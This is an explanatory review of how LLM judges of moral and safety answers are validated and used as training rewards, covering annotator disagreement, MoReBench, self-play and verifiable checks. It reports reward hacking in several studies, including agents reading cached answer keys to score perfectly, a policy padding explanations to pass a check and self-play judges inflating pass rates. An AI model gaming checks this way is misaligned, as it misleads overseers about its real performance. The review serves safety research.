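Careful readers can disagree about whether an answer to a moral question is good, whereas anyone can see that a refusal based on an invented policy is bad. Developers therefore have to decide what a judge of ethical answers should be right about before they can count its errors.

### Four standards of correctness

In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy stranger off a footbridge into its path. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) notes that most people say they would not push. Some forms of utilitarianism recommend pushing, because five deaths are worse than one, while Kantian ethics forbids using a person merely as a means. Suppose a chatbot replies, "Push, because five deaths are worse than one."

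| Standard | Mark the reply deserves |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a majority | Wrong, because most people would not push |
| Fidelity to a stated code | Right under a utilitarian code, wrong under a Kantian one |
| Quality of reasoning | Poor, because it ignores the main objection, though a fuller argument for pushing could score well |
| Moral truth | Right or wrong, but nobody has an agreed answer key |

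Passing this reply is an error under the majority standard but not under the utilitarian code, so a judge's false-positive rate for "correct" is meaningful only when the standard is stated.

*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that researchers often confuse: predicting how a population's judgments on a question will be distributed, and deriving a judgment validly from the principles of a stated theory. A model could predict how many people would refuse to push the man in the footbridge dilemma without being able to apply any moral theory, and one that applied utilitarianism correctly would often disagree with the public. Kierans and colleagues criticise a benchmark that is presented as a test of how models apply principles but scores which moral concerns they express. Utilitarians and Kantians both care about harm, so a high score for caring about harm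 does not show that a model can apply either theory.

Using moral truth as the standard has a deeper problem, because philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist and whether we can know them. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that an ethics benchmark presupposes both. They add that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. The Moral Machine website collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Those choices show what people say they prefer, but it doesn't follow that a car ought to act that way. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) grants that, if there are no moral facts, public acceptance is the closest thing to a measure of ethics, but objects that researchers often present such sociological facts as facts about ethics.

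Grading the reasoning may avoid these disputes, since people who disagree about a verdict may still agree that an argument overlooks something. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) grade five skills, including weighing the morally relevant features of a case and noticing when information is missing. However, a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following earlier work by Haas and colleagues, calls the facsimile problem. If a judge rewards that form, training will make the model produce more of it.

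### When annotators disagree

Developers often use the majority standard without discussing it when they reduce several people's ratings to one label. Most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. For the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of 104 after removing careless raters.

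Suppose 54 of those 104 people call a conversation unsafe and 50 call it safe. The majority label is "unsafe", and a judge that labels it "safe" gets the same penalty as if all 104 had called it unsafe. If five raters were drawn at random from the same group, their majority label would be "safe" about 46 percent of the time. The judge's measured error would then depend largely on which raters were drawn.

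Annotators' judgments can also differ by social group. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority voting discards minority views on toxicity and safety, and that accuracy figures then hide how much worse a model does for the people who were outvoted. Keeping individual ratings need not reduce accuracy. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trained models to preserve each annotator's perspective, and they matched or beat the baselines on seven subjective tasks. Their uncertainty also tracked human disagreement better.

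Even a single rater may find two answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when raters must choose one in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Suppose 40 of 100 raters consider a sarcastic comment not toxic, and the other 60 think either label is defensible. If those 60 choose "not toxic" when in doubt, the comment gets a unanimous label. A judge that finds the comment equally ambiguous but chooses "toxic" when in doubt is then scored as plainly wrong. In a test with five commercial models as toxicity judges, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed more than one reasonable rating.

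Pooled labels can also make judges look better than people. Researchers often compare the judge with the median of all the ratings, but compare each person with other individuals' ratings, which are noisier. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead compared each person with the median of the other raters. By that measure, the best judges from the original studies scored below people overall on three software benchmarks. The team also put a human rater in the judge's place, and on contested code summaries that person, like the judge, seemed to beat the panel. This happens because researchers select items on which the panel disagreed, which lowers the panel's agreement score but not an outsider's. The same problem would arise with contested moral answers.

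In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) kept the full spread of 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. The two shares were close when people agreed, but differed by about 34 percentage points for GPT models when people were almost evenly split, where the models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". For example, if 52 percent of people say "acceptable" and a model always says it, the model matches the majority label but is 48 points from the human share.

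The data should therefore keep the spread of labels, especially for safety. If 20 of 104 people see a danger in a reply, a developer may want to investigate it, but a majority label of "safe" would hide their objections. The spread alone is not enough to determine what to do about the reply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) points out that disagreement may reflect real differences in belief or mistakes. Someone must also choose how many objections are enough to block a reply, which Guerdan and colleagues treat as a policy decision.

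### A tournament of arguments

In October 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue better also makes better moral judgments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took their training dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, extracted 185 dilemmas and translated each into logical statements: a premise P that describes the situation, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. Z3, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, then kept a dilemma only if it met three conditions:

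- P and D₁ can both hold.
- P and D₂ can both hold.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold.

This left 156 dilemmas that, as encoded, allow a person to fulfil either duty but not both. Without this check, the policy might earn rewards for proposing an easy compromise. The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), for a total of 780 prompts.

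The policy was the smaller Gemma 4 4B. For each prompt it wrote eight arguments from the assigned framework. The same model, with the same updated weights, then judged every pair in both orders. The judging prompt listed 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections. Only the overall verdict counted towards the reward, and a presentation flip counted as a tie. The researchers estimated a strength s for each argument from these results:

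P(argument i beats argument j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

The parameter ν is greater than 1, which allows ties. If two arguments are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins 40 percent of the time and they tie 20 percent of the time. An argument's reward was its strength, lowered if the argument was longer than the group's average and raised if it was shorter. Its advantage was that reward minus the average reward of the other seven. The researchers applied this training signal only to the visible answer, not to the reasoning the model wrote beforehand.

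The 4B judge was tested on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. When it chose the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the crowdworkers 78.5 percent of the time. The 31B model, which was not used as a judge during training, reached 80.4 percent. Both did much better when the human preference was clear. The 4B judge agreed with the crowdworkers 55.0 percent of the time when their ratings of the two arguments differed least, and 93.3 percent of the time when they differed most.

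These figures leave out the pairs without a stable winner, which made up 33.5 percent of all pairs for the 4B judge and 10.7 percent for the 31B judge. Counting every pair, the 4B judge identified the crowdworkers' favourite only about 52 percent of the time and the 31B judge about 72 percent. The paper also reports that the 31B judge agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with one another, but that result doesn't cover the judge that supplied the rewards. Nobody checked the judge on the policy's own arguments. Even perfect agreement about argument quality would not show that the judge can tell which side is morally right, since a good argument can support the wrong side.

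### Why the solver secures the question and not the answer

The prompt for extracting dilemmas includes the example of a man who steals bread for a starving child. One duty requires him to take the bread if the child is starving, and the other forbids him to take it. Z3 can prove that he cannot obey both. But the logical statements don't specify whether a child's life matters more than a baker's property, so the solver has no basis for preferring an argument for the theft to one against it. The check would also pass a duty to save a drowning child and a duty to arrive at lunch on time if no one could do both, though hardly anyone would call that a dilemma.

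De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest weighting the duties. A solver could then find the action that satisfies the duties with the greatest total weight, but someone would first have to decide how much each duty weighs, which is usually the moral question itself.

Z3 also checks only the encoding, not the novel. The extraction prompt included an instruction to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, so some conflicts may come from the encoding rather than the novel. The bread example is faulty because its premise states that the man has already taken the bread, which makes the duty not to take it impossible to fulfil. Z3 would catch this error and reject the example. In a batch of 130 synthetic dilemmas for a comparison run, it rejected 20 because both duties could be met and 9 because the encoding was faulty.

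### Firmer verdicts, but not better ones

The researchers then tested the policy on three benchmarks that it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips on ambiguous dilemmas (MoralChoice) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect advice (ELEPHANT) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
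| Correct moral of a fable (MORABLES) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

MoralChoice presents two possible actions in both orders, and the policy changed its verdict between orders less than half as often after training. ELEPHANT, which consists of posts from people seeking advice, measures moral sycophancy by presenting a conflict from each person's side and counting how often the model sides with whoever is telling the story. Training made almost no difference to this rate. The policy became somewhat more likely to accept the assumptions in a user's question and somewhat worse at choosing a fable's moral from five options.

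The policy had clearly learned a writing style, using "must" and "should" much more often and "because" and "even if" less often. Within each group of eight answers, the judge rewarded words of obligation more than any other reported feature. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training despite the length penalty, because the penalty only compares an answer with others in its group and so does not penalize growth shared by all eight.

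De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for firm conclusions builds on the user's premises because they are the easiest to use. The training prompts may have encouraged this, since they presented the facts of each dilemma as given. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether firm conclusions and acceptance of the user's premises increased together during training.

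The framing result is also the least certain of the five. The policy itself scored framing acceptance. When the 31B model scored the same replies, the rate was 54.3 percent before training and 58.6 percent after. The rate rose under both judges, but their scores differed too much to establish how common the problem was. The results for flips, sycophancy and fables are firmer because they needed no judge, although "correct" on MORABLES means matching one reference moral for each fable.

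Other comparisons suggest that consistency is easy to obtain. With four randomly chosen example answers in its prompt and no training, the original model flipped on 4.3 percent of the ambiguous dilemmas, fewer than the trained policy, but it accepted the user's framing in 81.4 percent of its replies. Four examples chosen for MoralChoice reduced flips to 2.1 percent. On ELEPHANT, a different set of examples chosen to discourage sycophancy reduced sycophancy to 26.8 percent but still raised framing acceptance to 29.0 percent. Two further training runs, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's reasoning, reduced flips by nearly the same amount as the main run but resulted in slightly more sycophancy.

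After training, the model's advice was more consistent, but its judging was less so. When it compared the human-written arguments again, it flipped on 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent. A developer who checked only its advice would have missed this. All the evidence comes from one small model, with a single run of each version, so a larger model or a separate judge could give different results. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that stable moral verdicts are sound.

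### Two readings of MoReBench

The DeepMind researchers used the policy itself to set the standard for a good argument. *MoReBench* (2025) instead uses standards written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria weighted from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Some scenarios are everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI agent must make the decision itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

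The rubric criteria concern how a model reasons. To check that they didn't favour one conclusion, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. Arguments for the two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Measured against one expert's labels, the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had a macro F1 of about 76 in its worst of five categories of answers. That expert and a second who labelled the answers agreed at a kappa of 0.75.

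On average, the models' written reasoning satisfied 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations logically. Part of the gap may arise because even an empty answer satisfies a criterion that only forbids something. A separate set of 150 scenarios tests how faithfully models follow a stated moral theory. Models did best with Kantian ethics (65.9 percent) and utilitarianism (64.8), and worst with Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7), which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people.

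In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores underrate the models. An essay need not mention every consideration its author can think of, so they had models write rubrics, as the philosophers had done. Rubrics by three frontier models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the content of the human rubrics, while the same models' essays scored 68.2 to 71.9 percent. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, considerations found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those found only in the human ones by 2.26 to 1.

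That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly half of the criteria that only the models included concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as whether the answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion. Criteria about consequences, harm and benefit were split about evenly, with 917 found only in human rubrics and 878 only in the models'. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' additions may not count as substantive moral considerations.

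They also found that 44 percent of the human criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should not depend on one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. The new wording raised average scores from 70.9 to 89.3 percent, again with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-5.4's own score rose by 19.6 points, close to the average rise of 18.4, so there is little sign that its wording favoured its own answers.

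Zhu and Lazar are right that a score of 70 percent does not show that a model reasons badly. They note that nobody has compared models with people on the same essay task, but MoReBench offers a partial comparison, because the experts' strong arguments, of about 500 words each, also fell well short of a perfect score. The rise to 89.3 percent is harder to interpret, because more general criteria are easier to meet whether or not the old ones were unfair. With the new wording, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Small models may be better at moral analysis than expected, or the test may no longer distinguish good analysis from adequate work.

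Kierans and colleagues object that MoReBench can reward an answer that mentions a consideration without integrating it, and Zhu and Lazar accept that their method does not test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. Gemma 4 4B is a newer relative of the small model that did so well on the rewritten rubrics. Before any training on arguments, it sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3 percent of the DeepMind tests. A model may be able to identify most of the relevant considerations and still defer to the user about which ones matter.

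Neither version of the rubrics is clearly better for training. The original criteria could push a policy towards one philosopher's line of argument. The rewritten ones avoid some of that, but two of the weakest models already met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria with positive weights. A criterion that every answer in a group meets does not affect their advantages, so most of the rewritten criteria would contribute little to GRPO training.

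## 2026: Checks with known answers as anchors for a judge

A program can't decide which side of a moral dilemma is right, but it can check parts of many answers. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent handle referrals and forbids it to send patient records to outside addresses. Deciding whether the agent explained a delay kindly takes judgment, but a program can check the server log to see whether the agent sent a file outside. A check like this is a verifiable anchor, because it has a known answer that doesn't depend on the judge. Developers can use such anchors in four ways.

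| Use | What the developers do with the log |
|---|---|
| Hidden audit | Keep it out of training and compare it with the judge's verdicts |
| Training data for the judge | Reward the judge for spotting the runs in which a record left the hospital |
| Hard condition | Give every such run a reward of zero, whatever the judge's score |
| Part of a mixed reward | Add points for a clean log to the judge's score for everything else |

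The same check can't serve well as both a reward and a hidden audit. An agent trained against the log might learn to paste records into a web form that the log doesn't cover. The log would then show no problem, so developers need to keep some checks out of training.

### A hidden audit of self-play

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies self-play, in which a model learns from its own verdicts on its own answers. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each training question and then judged them without the answer key. Training made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. Throughout, a program ran a hidden audit by comparing the final answers with the key, but neither the policy nor the judge had access to the results.

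On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent. The new wrong answers that the judge passed were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so a correction for length would not have caught them. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, not the training algorithm.

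Accuracy was so low because Zhou switched off the policy's step-by-step reasoning to imitate a model at the limit of its ability. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose in three of five runs.

### What limits the gap

The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the true accuracy. Let A be the accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes some correct answers and some wrong ones:

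pass rate = A × (1 − FNR) + (1 − A) × FPR

Subtracting A gives the gap:

gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, 200 of them correct. The judge accepts 190 of the correct answers and 720 of the 800 wrong ones, so its FNR is 5 percent and its FPR is 90 percent. The gap between the 91 percent pass rate and the true 20 percent is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.71, or 71 points. If the judge has the same error rates on a policy that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, the gap is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

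Since FPR can't exceed 1 and FNR can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − A, which is 80 points for the first policy and 10 for the second. This bound follows from the fact that no judge can pass more than 100 percent of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It could fail only in the form used for Zhou's comparisons, which takes accuracy from before training and so assumes that accuracy doesn't fall. The comparisons are informative because they show how close the gap came to the bound. With reasoning off, the gap reached about 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. With reasoning on, the policy was right 84 percent of the time before training, and the gap was 0.09 out of 0.16.

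For safety, A is the share of replies that are safe. A small gap is then weak evidence that the judge is good, because the second policy in the example has a small gap even though its judge passes nine in ten bad answers. The gap would grow if users started asking harder questions and more replies were unsafe.

### Errors shared across model families

A natural precaution is to add judges from other companies. Zhou gave the policy's wrong answers to several other judges that were not used in training. The table shows how many of those answers they accepted in one run.

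| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Training against one judge had made the policy's errors more convincing to all three judges. The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone, and its average over three runs was worse, at 65 percent. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel in the table would still have accepted about 47 percent of wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Most of its failure therefore came from the number of wrong answers each judge accepted, and the overlap between their errors added about 8 points.

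When Zhou used the panel itself as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap without any training. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

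effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7 percent, below its best member's 84.2 percent. More complex methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct labels.

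Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. But the same calculation gave 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of the errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in errors between different types of judge. Three LLM judges marked 84 rubric items on which a decision model called Decider had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation in the paper is that the criterion's wording pointed clearly to one answer and the human label to another. In that case, the rubric or the label needs correcting, and replacing the judges would not help.

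### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer when in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and counted a candidate as accepted only if the two answers matched. With this change, the judge accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, even though it could see the candidate throughout.

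In an invented example, a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50. The policy writes that 6 × 12 = 82, so 32 rolls remain. A judge reading this may find the steps orderly and miss the multiplication error, but if it has already written down the correct answer, 22, it will find that 32 doesn't match.

A wrong answer can now pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved about 93 percent of these problems on its own, so at most about 7 percent of wrong answers should pass. The measured rate was lower because two models that get the same problem wrong often give different answers.

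Zheng and colleagues had earlier tried a similar idea, putting GPT-4's own solution in the judging prompt. Zhou attributes the improvement to independence from the candidate, but some of it may come from extra reasoning. The ordinary judging prompt asked for a short structured reply with the score first, so the judge had little room to recalculate anything before scoring.

Zhou also trained with a stricter version of the reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

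The method requires a judge that can solve the task, an answer a program can match, and a judge and policy that don't tend to make the same mistakes. On programming problems, where Zhou had a judge pick the best of 16 programs, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. Frontier judges can solve far harder problems than these, so the method should work for them on more tasks.

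A safety judge could write down the maximum dose of a drug before reading a reply, then compare it with the dose in the reply. It can't check a whole reply to someone in despair against a prewritten answer in this way, because two good replies may not share a single sentence. But it could first list what a safe reply must cover, such as whether the person has the means of self-harm at hand. Zhou suggests committing to a rubric in this way but did not test it, and the judge would still miss any danger it left off the list.

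### Training a judge on checkable tasks

Even when an answer as a whole can't be checked, developers can train the judge on other answers that can be. The judge in *CompassJudger-2* (2025) was trained this way. It reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches a known label and 0 if not. To teach a judge to assess safety, a developer could copy a sound medical answer, multiply the dose in the copy by a hundred, and reward the judge for choosing the original.

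The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this idea to train its open model Kimi K2. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model acts as both policy and critic. It writes several replies to each open-ended prompt and ranks them in pairs using a set of rubrics, and the ranking becomes the reward. Training also keeps updating the critic with K2's replies to prompts whose answers a program can verify. For example, if K2 solves an equation twice and gets it right only once, the program identifies the correct solution, and the update makes the critic more likely to prefer it. The updated critic then compares replies to open-ended prompts, such as a message from a grieving user.

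This keeps the critic up to date with the policy, which addresses one cause of distribution shift. But the scheme assumes that getting better at judging equations also makes the critic better at judging creativity, helpfulness and safety. Moonshot says the skill transfers, and its evidence is the performance of the finished model. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth on the public Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 votes. It also won 85.0 percent of the creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, but a language model judges those, and Liu and colleagues' policy scored even higher with invented refusals.

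In Moonshot's safety tests, K2 did better than three other open models on some attacks and worse on others. With one gradual jailbreak aimed at harmful content, K2 passed 64.7 percent of the tests and Qwen3 86.3 percent. None of these results isolates the critic's effect. To measure it, Moonshot would have to train two versions of K2, one with the updates from checkable tasks and one without, and have people compare the two versions' judgments of open-ended replies.

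Some indirect evidence suggests that the skill transfers poorly. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, judges that differed widely in accuracy on questions with known answers agreed with people on MT-Bench about equally often. But people disagree with one another on MT-Bench, which may hide a real improvement.

To discourage reward hacking, K2's rubrics penalise praise for the user and any sentence that explains why the reply is good, which might have caught the self-praise in those invented refusals. They also penalise hedges such as "this may not be accurate", and Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may overstate its certainty as a result. This could be a problem in medical advice, where a hedge can be the most important part of a sentence.

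### Checks that overrule the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for improving AI agents that review contracts and code. The system never accepts a change on the judge's approval alone. One model proposes a change to an agent's prompt, fixed checks inspect the change, and a judge then grades it. If a check fails, the system rejects the change whatever grade the judge gives. One check looks for text that would make the agent read files or run commands. If a change passes both stages, the system applies it, tests the agent again and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

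Wahi built these checks after several failures. In one early test, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies and silently gave every item a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

In another, agents found cached answer keys in their working folders and scored 47 out of 47, compared with 68.1 percent without access to those files. Wahi noticed the cheating because the key's answer to one case was wrong, and no honest analysis could produce it. The system now deliberately includes such impossible cases as a hidden audit, since any agent that passes one has probably seen the key.

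Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of changes. Six were changes that the judge had approved but that made the agent worse, in one case lowering its pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Three were attempts to add instructions about files or commands. The count somewhat overstates what the fixed checks achieved, because it includes the placeholder incident, which only a human audit caught. In some test suites, an LLM judge also decides whether a case passes, so those pass rates are not independent of a judge.

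A hard condition can also do harm if its known answer is wrong. In one case, a software error labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the scoring counted that as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the agent's tax rules. Wahi's evidence is a useful record of what goes wrong in practice, but it comes from one family of models, with 9 to 100 cases per suite and no comparison run without the checks.

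In reinforcement learning, the reward formula can contain the hard condition. *Anchor* (2026) gives one for agents that plan business operations. It has scores from 0 to 100 for constraints met (c), quality of the plan (o) and tidy documentation (h):

- Reward = 0 if the agent triggers a forbidden condition
- Reward = 0.25c if any constraint fails
- Reward = 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h if every constraint passes

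A plan that meets nine of ten constraints scores 22.5 regardless of its quality, while one that meets all ten scores at least 25. If a judge supplied the quality score, it could choose among valid plans but could not rank an invalid plan above a valid one.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) uses a similar structure. A reply with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. But a model assigns the safety score, and if it misses a dangerous instruction in a reply, that reply can still earn the full reward for helpfulness.

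### Mixed rewards

A hard condition gives no signal when every answer fails it, so developers often combine a check with a judge's score. Simply adding the two can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. Suppose the reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus twice a judge's score between 0 and 1. A wrong answer that the judge rates 0.9 gets 1.8, and a correct one that it rates 0.3 gets 1.6. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports poor results from simple addition and instead keeps the judge's scores within separate ranges for correct and wrong answers. If wrong answers can get 0 to 0.2 and correct ones 0.8 to 1, the judge's score can only affect the ranking within each group.

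That protection does not cover prompts for which all the answers are wrong. Ordinary GRPO would still give the most plausible wrong answer a large positive advantage.

*AlphaAlign* (2025) applies a mixed reward to safety. For harmful requests, a program checks whether the answer contains a known refusal phrase, such as "Sorry, I can't comply". For harmless requests, a refusal earns nothing and other answers earn points according to a helpfulness score. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a phrase match alone can't detect a reply that refuses in its first sentence and complies in its second.

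A judge can also choose which statement to check. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic picks one statement in a short biography that is probably false, and an outside validator checks it against Wikipedia. If the validator finds it false, the critic earns the reward. Otherwise, the writer does. With Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The same validator produced the training labels and the final scores, so its mistakes could affect both.

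Two further tests with a smaller model showed that the method depends on the validator's verdicts and on continued updates to the critic. With random verdicts, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model. When the researchers stopped updating the critic, the writer learned to work around its habits, partly by including fewer facts. In a medical version, the critic might pick out the most suspicious dose and a program might look it up, but the program could not settle an objection to the tone.

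### Partial checks can be exploited too

Flattery has no effect on a fixed program, but the program can still check the wrong thing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. A rule might block an email if it contains a password and the recipient is outside the company. The model being trained has to explain such decisions by naming the features that caused them. Each situation has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, which gives 124,416 possible situations. A program can search all of them for the smallest sets of features that force each decision, so the researchers know exactly how good an explanation is.

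They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several incomplete checks and used the exact check as a hidden audit. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731.

| Training reward | What earns it | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Naming the relevant features and no others | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Sufficiency | Naming enough features to force the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
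| Recall | Naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Giving the right decision, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| LLM judge | As in the exact check, but a model picks out the features named | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the check gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and one late explanation named eight features when three determined the decision. The eight features do force the decision, so they pass the check, but a reader would not learn why the rule blocked the action. With the decision-only check, nearly every answer soon earned full marks, so in 137 of 150 steps all the advantages were zero and the model learned nothing.

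The researchers call a check optimistic if it overrates answers on average. In their experiments, optimistic checks did more harm than pessimistic ones with the same amount of misranking, because a policy can move towards whatever the check overrates. They recommend leaning towards pessimism, although for a safety judge that could mean more refusals of harmless requests.

They could also estimate the danger before training. They wrote explanations of known quality, some complete and some padded, and measured how often each check preferred the worse of two. The decision-only check preferred the worse one 50.4 percent of the time, which is about chance, and the sufficiency check 20.8 percent. In a similar test, the LLM judge preferred the worse one only 9 percent of the time, and training against it did no measurable harm. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and the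 judge only had to recognise which features an explanation named.

The padding appeared again when the researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment with other software and models. The true score was lower than with the exact check in all ten repeats, clearly so in seven, but the drop was at most 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. The researchers could not explain why the drop was smaller.

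### Which parts of an answer can be anchored

These invented examples show how far fixed checks could reach in safety and ethics.

| Subject | A program could check | A judge or a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The emergency number is right for the user's country | Whether a frightened parent would understand that the call is urgent |
| Medicines | The dose is below the listed maximum | Whether the drug suits this patient |
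| AI agents | The log contains no forbidden action | Whether a permitted action was careless |
| Moral conflicts | The laws and facts cited are real | Which duty should give way |

Checks work best on facts, numbers and recorded actions. Even the solver that confirmed the dilemmas from novels could show only that two duties conflicted. The checkable parts are still worth checking, because a wrong emergency number can be fatal and a judge might miss it in a well-written reply.

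Once a policy has learned to pass a check, though, the check stops influencing what it learns. Suppose half the reward for a reply to the parent whose toddler swallowed paracetamol tablets depends on giving the right number to call, and half on a judge's score. At first, four of eight replies give the number, and those four earn an extra half point. Later all eight give it, and the half point cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The judge's score then determines every advantage. If the scores range only from 0.60 to 0.62, dividing by their spread turns those differences into advantages of normal size. If the judge slightly prefers a calm tone, the policy will keep giving the right number but sound increasingly calm, until the parent may no longer realise that the call is urgent.

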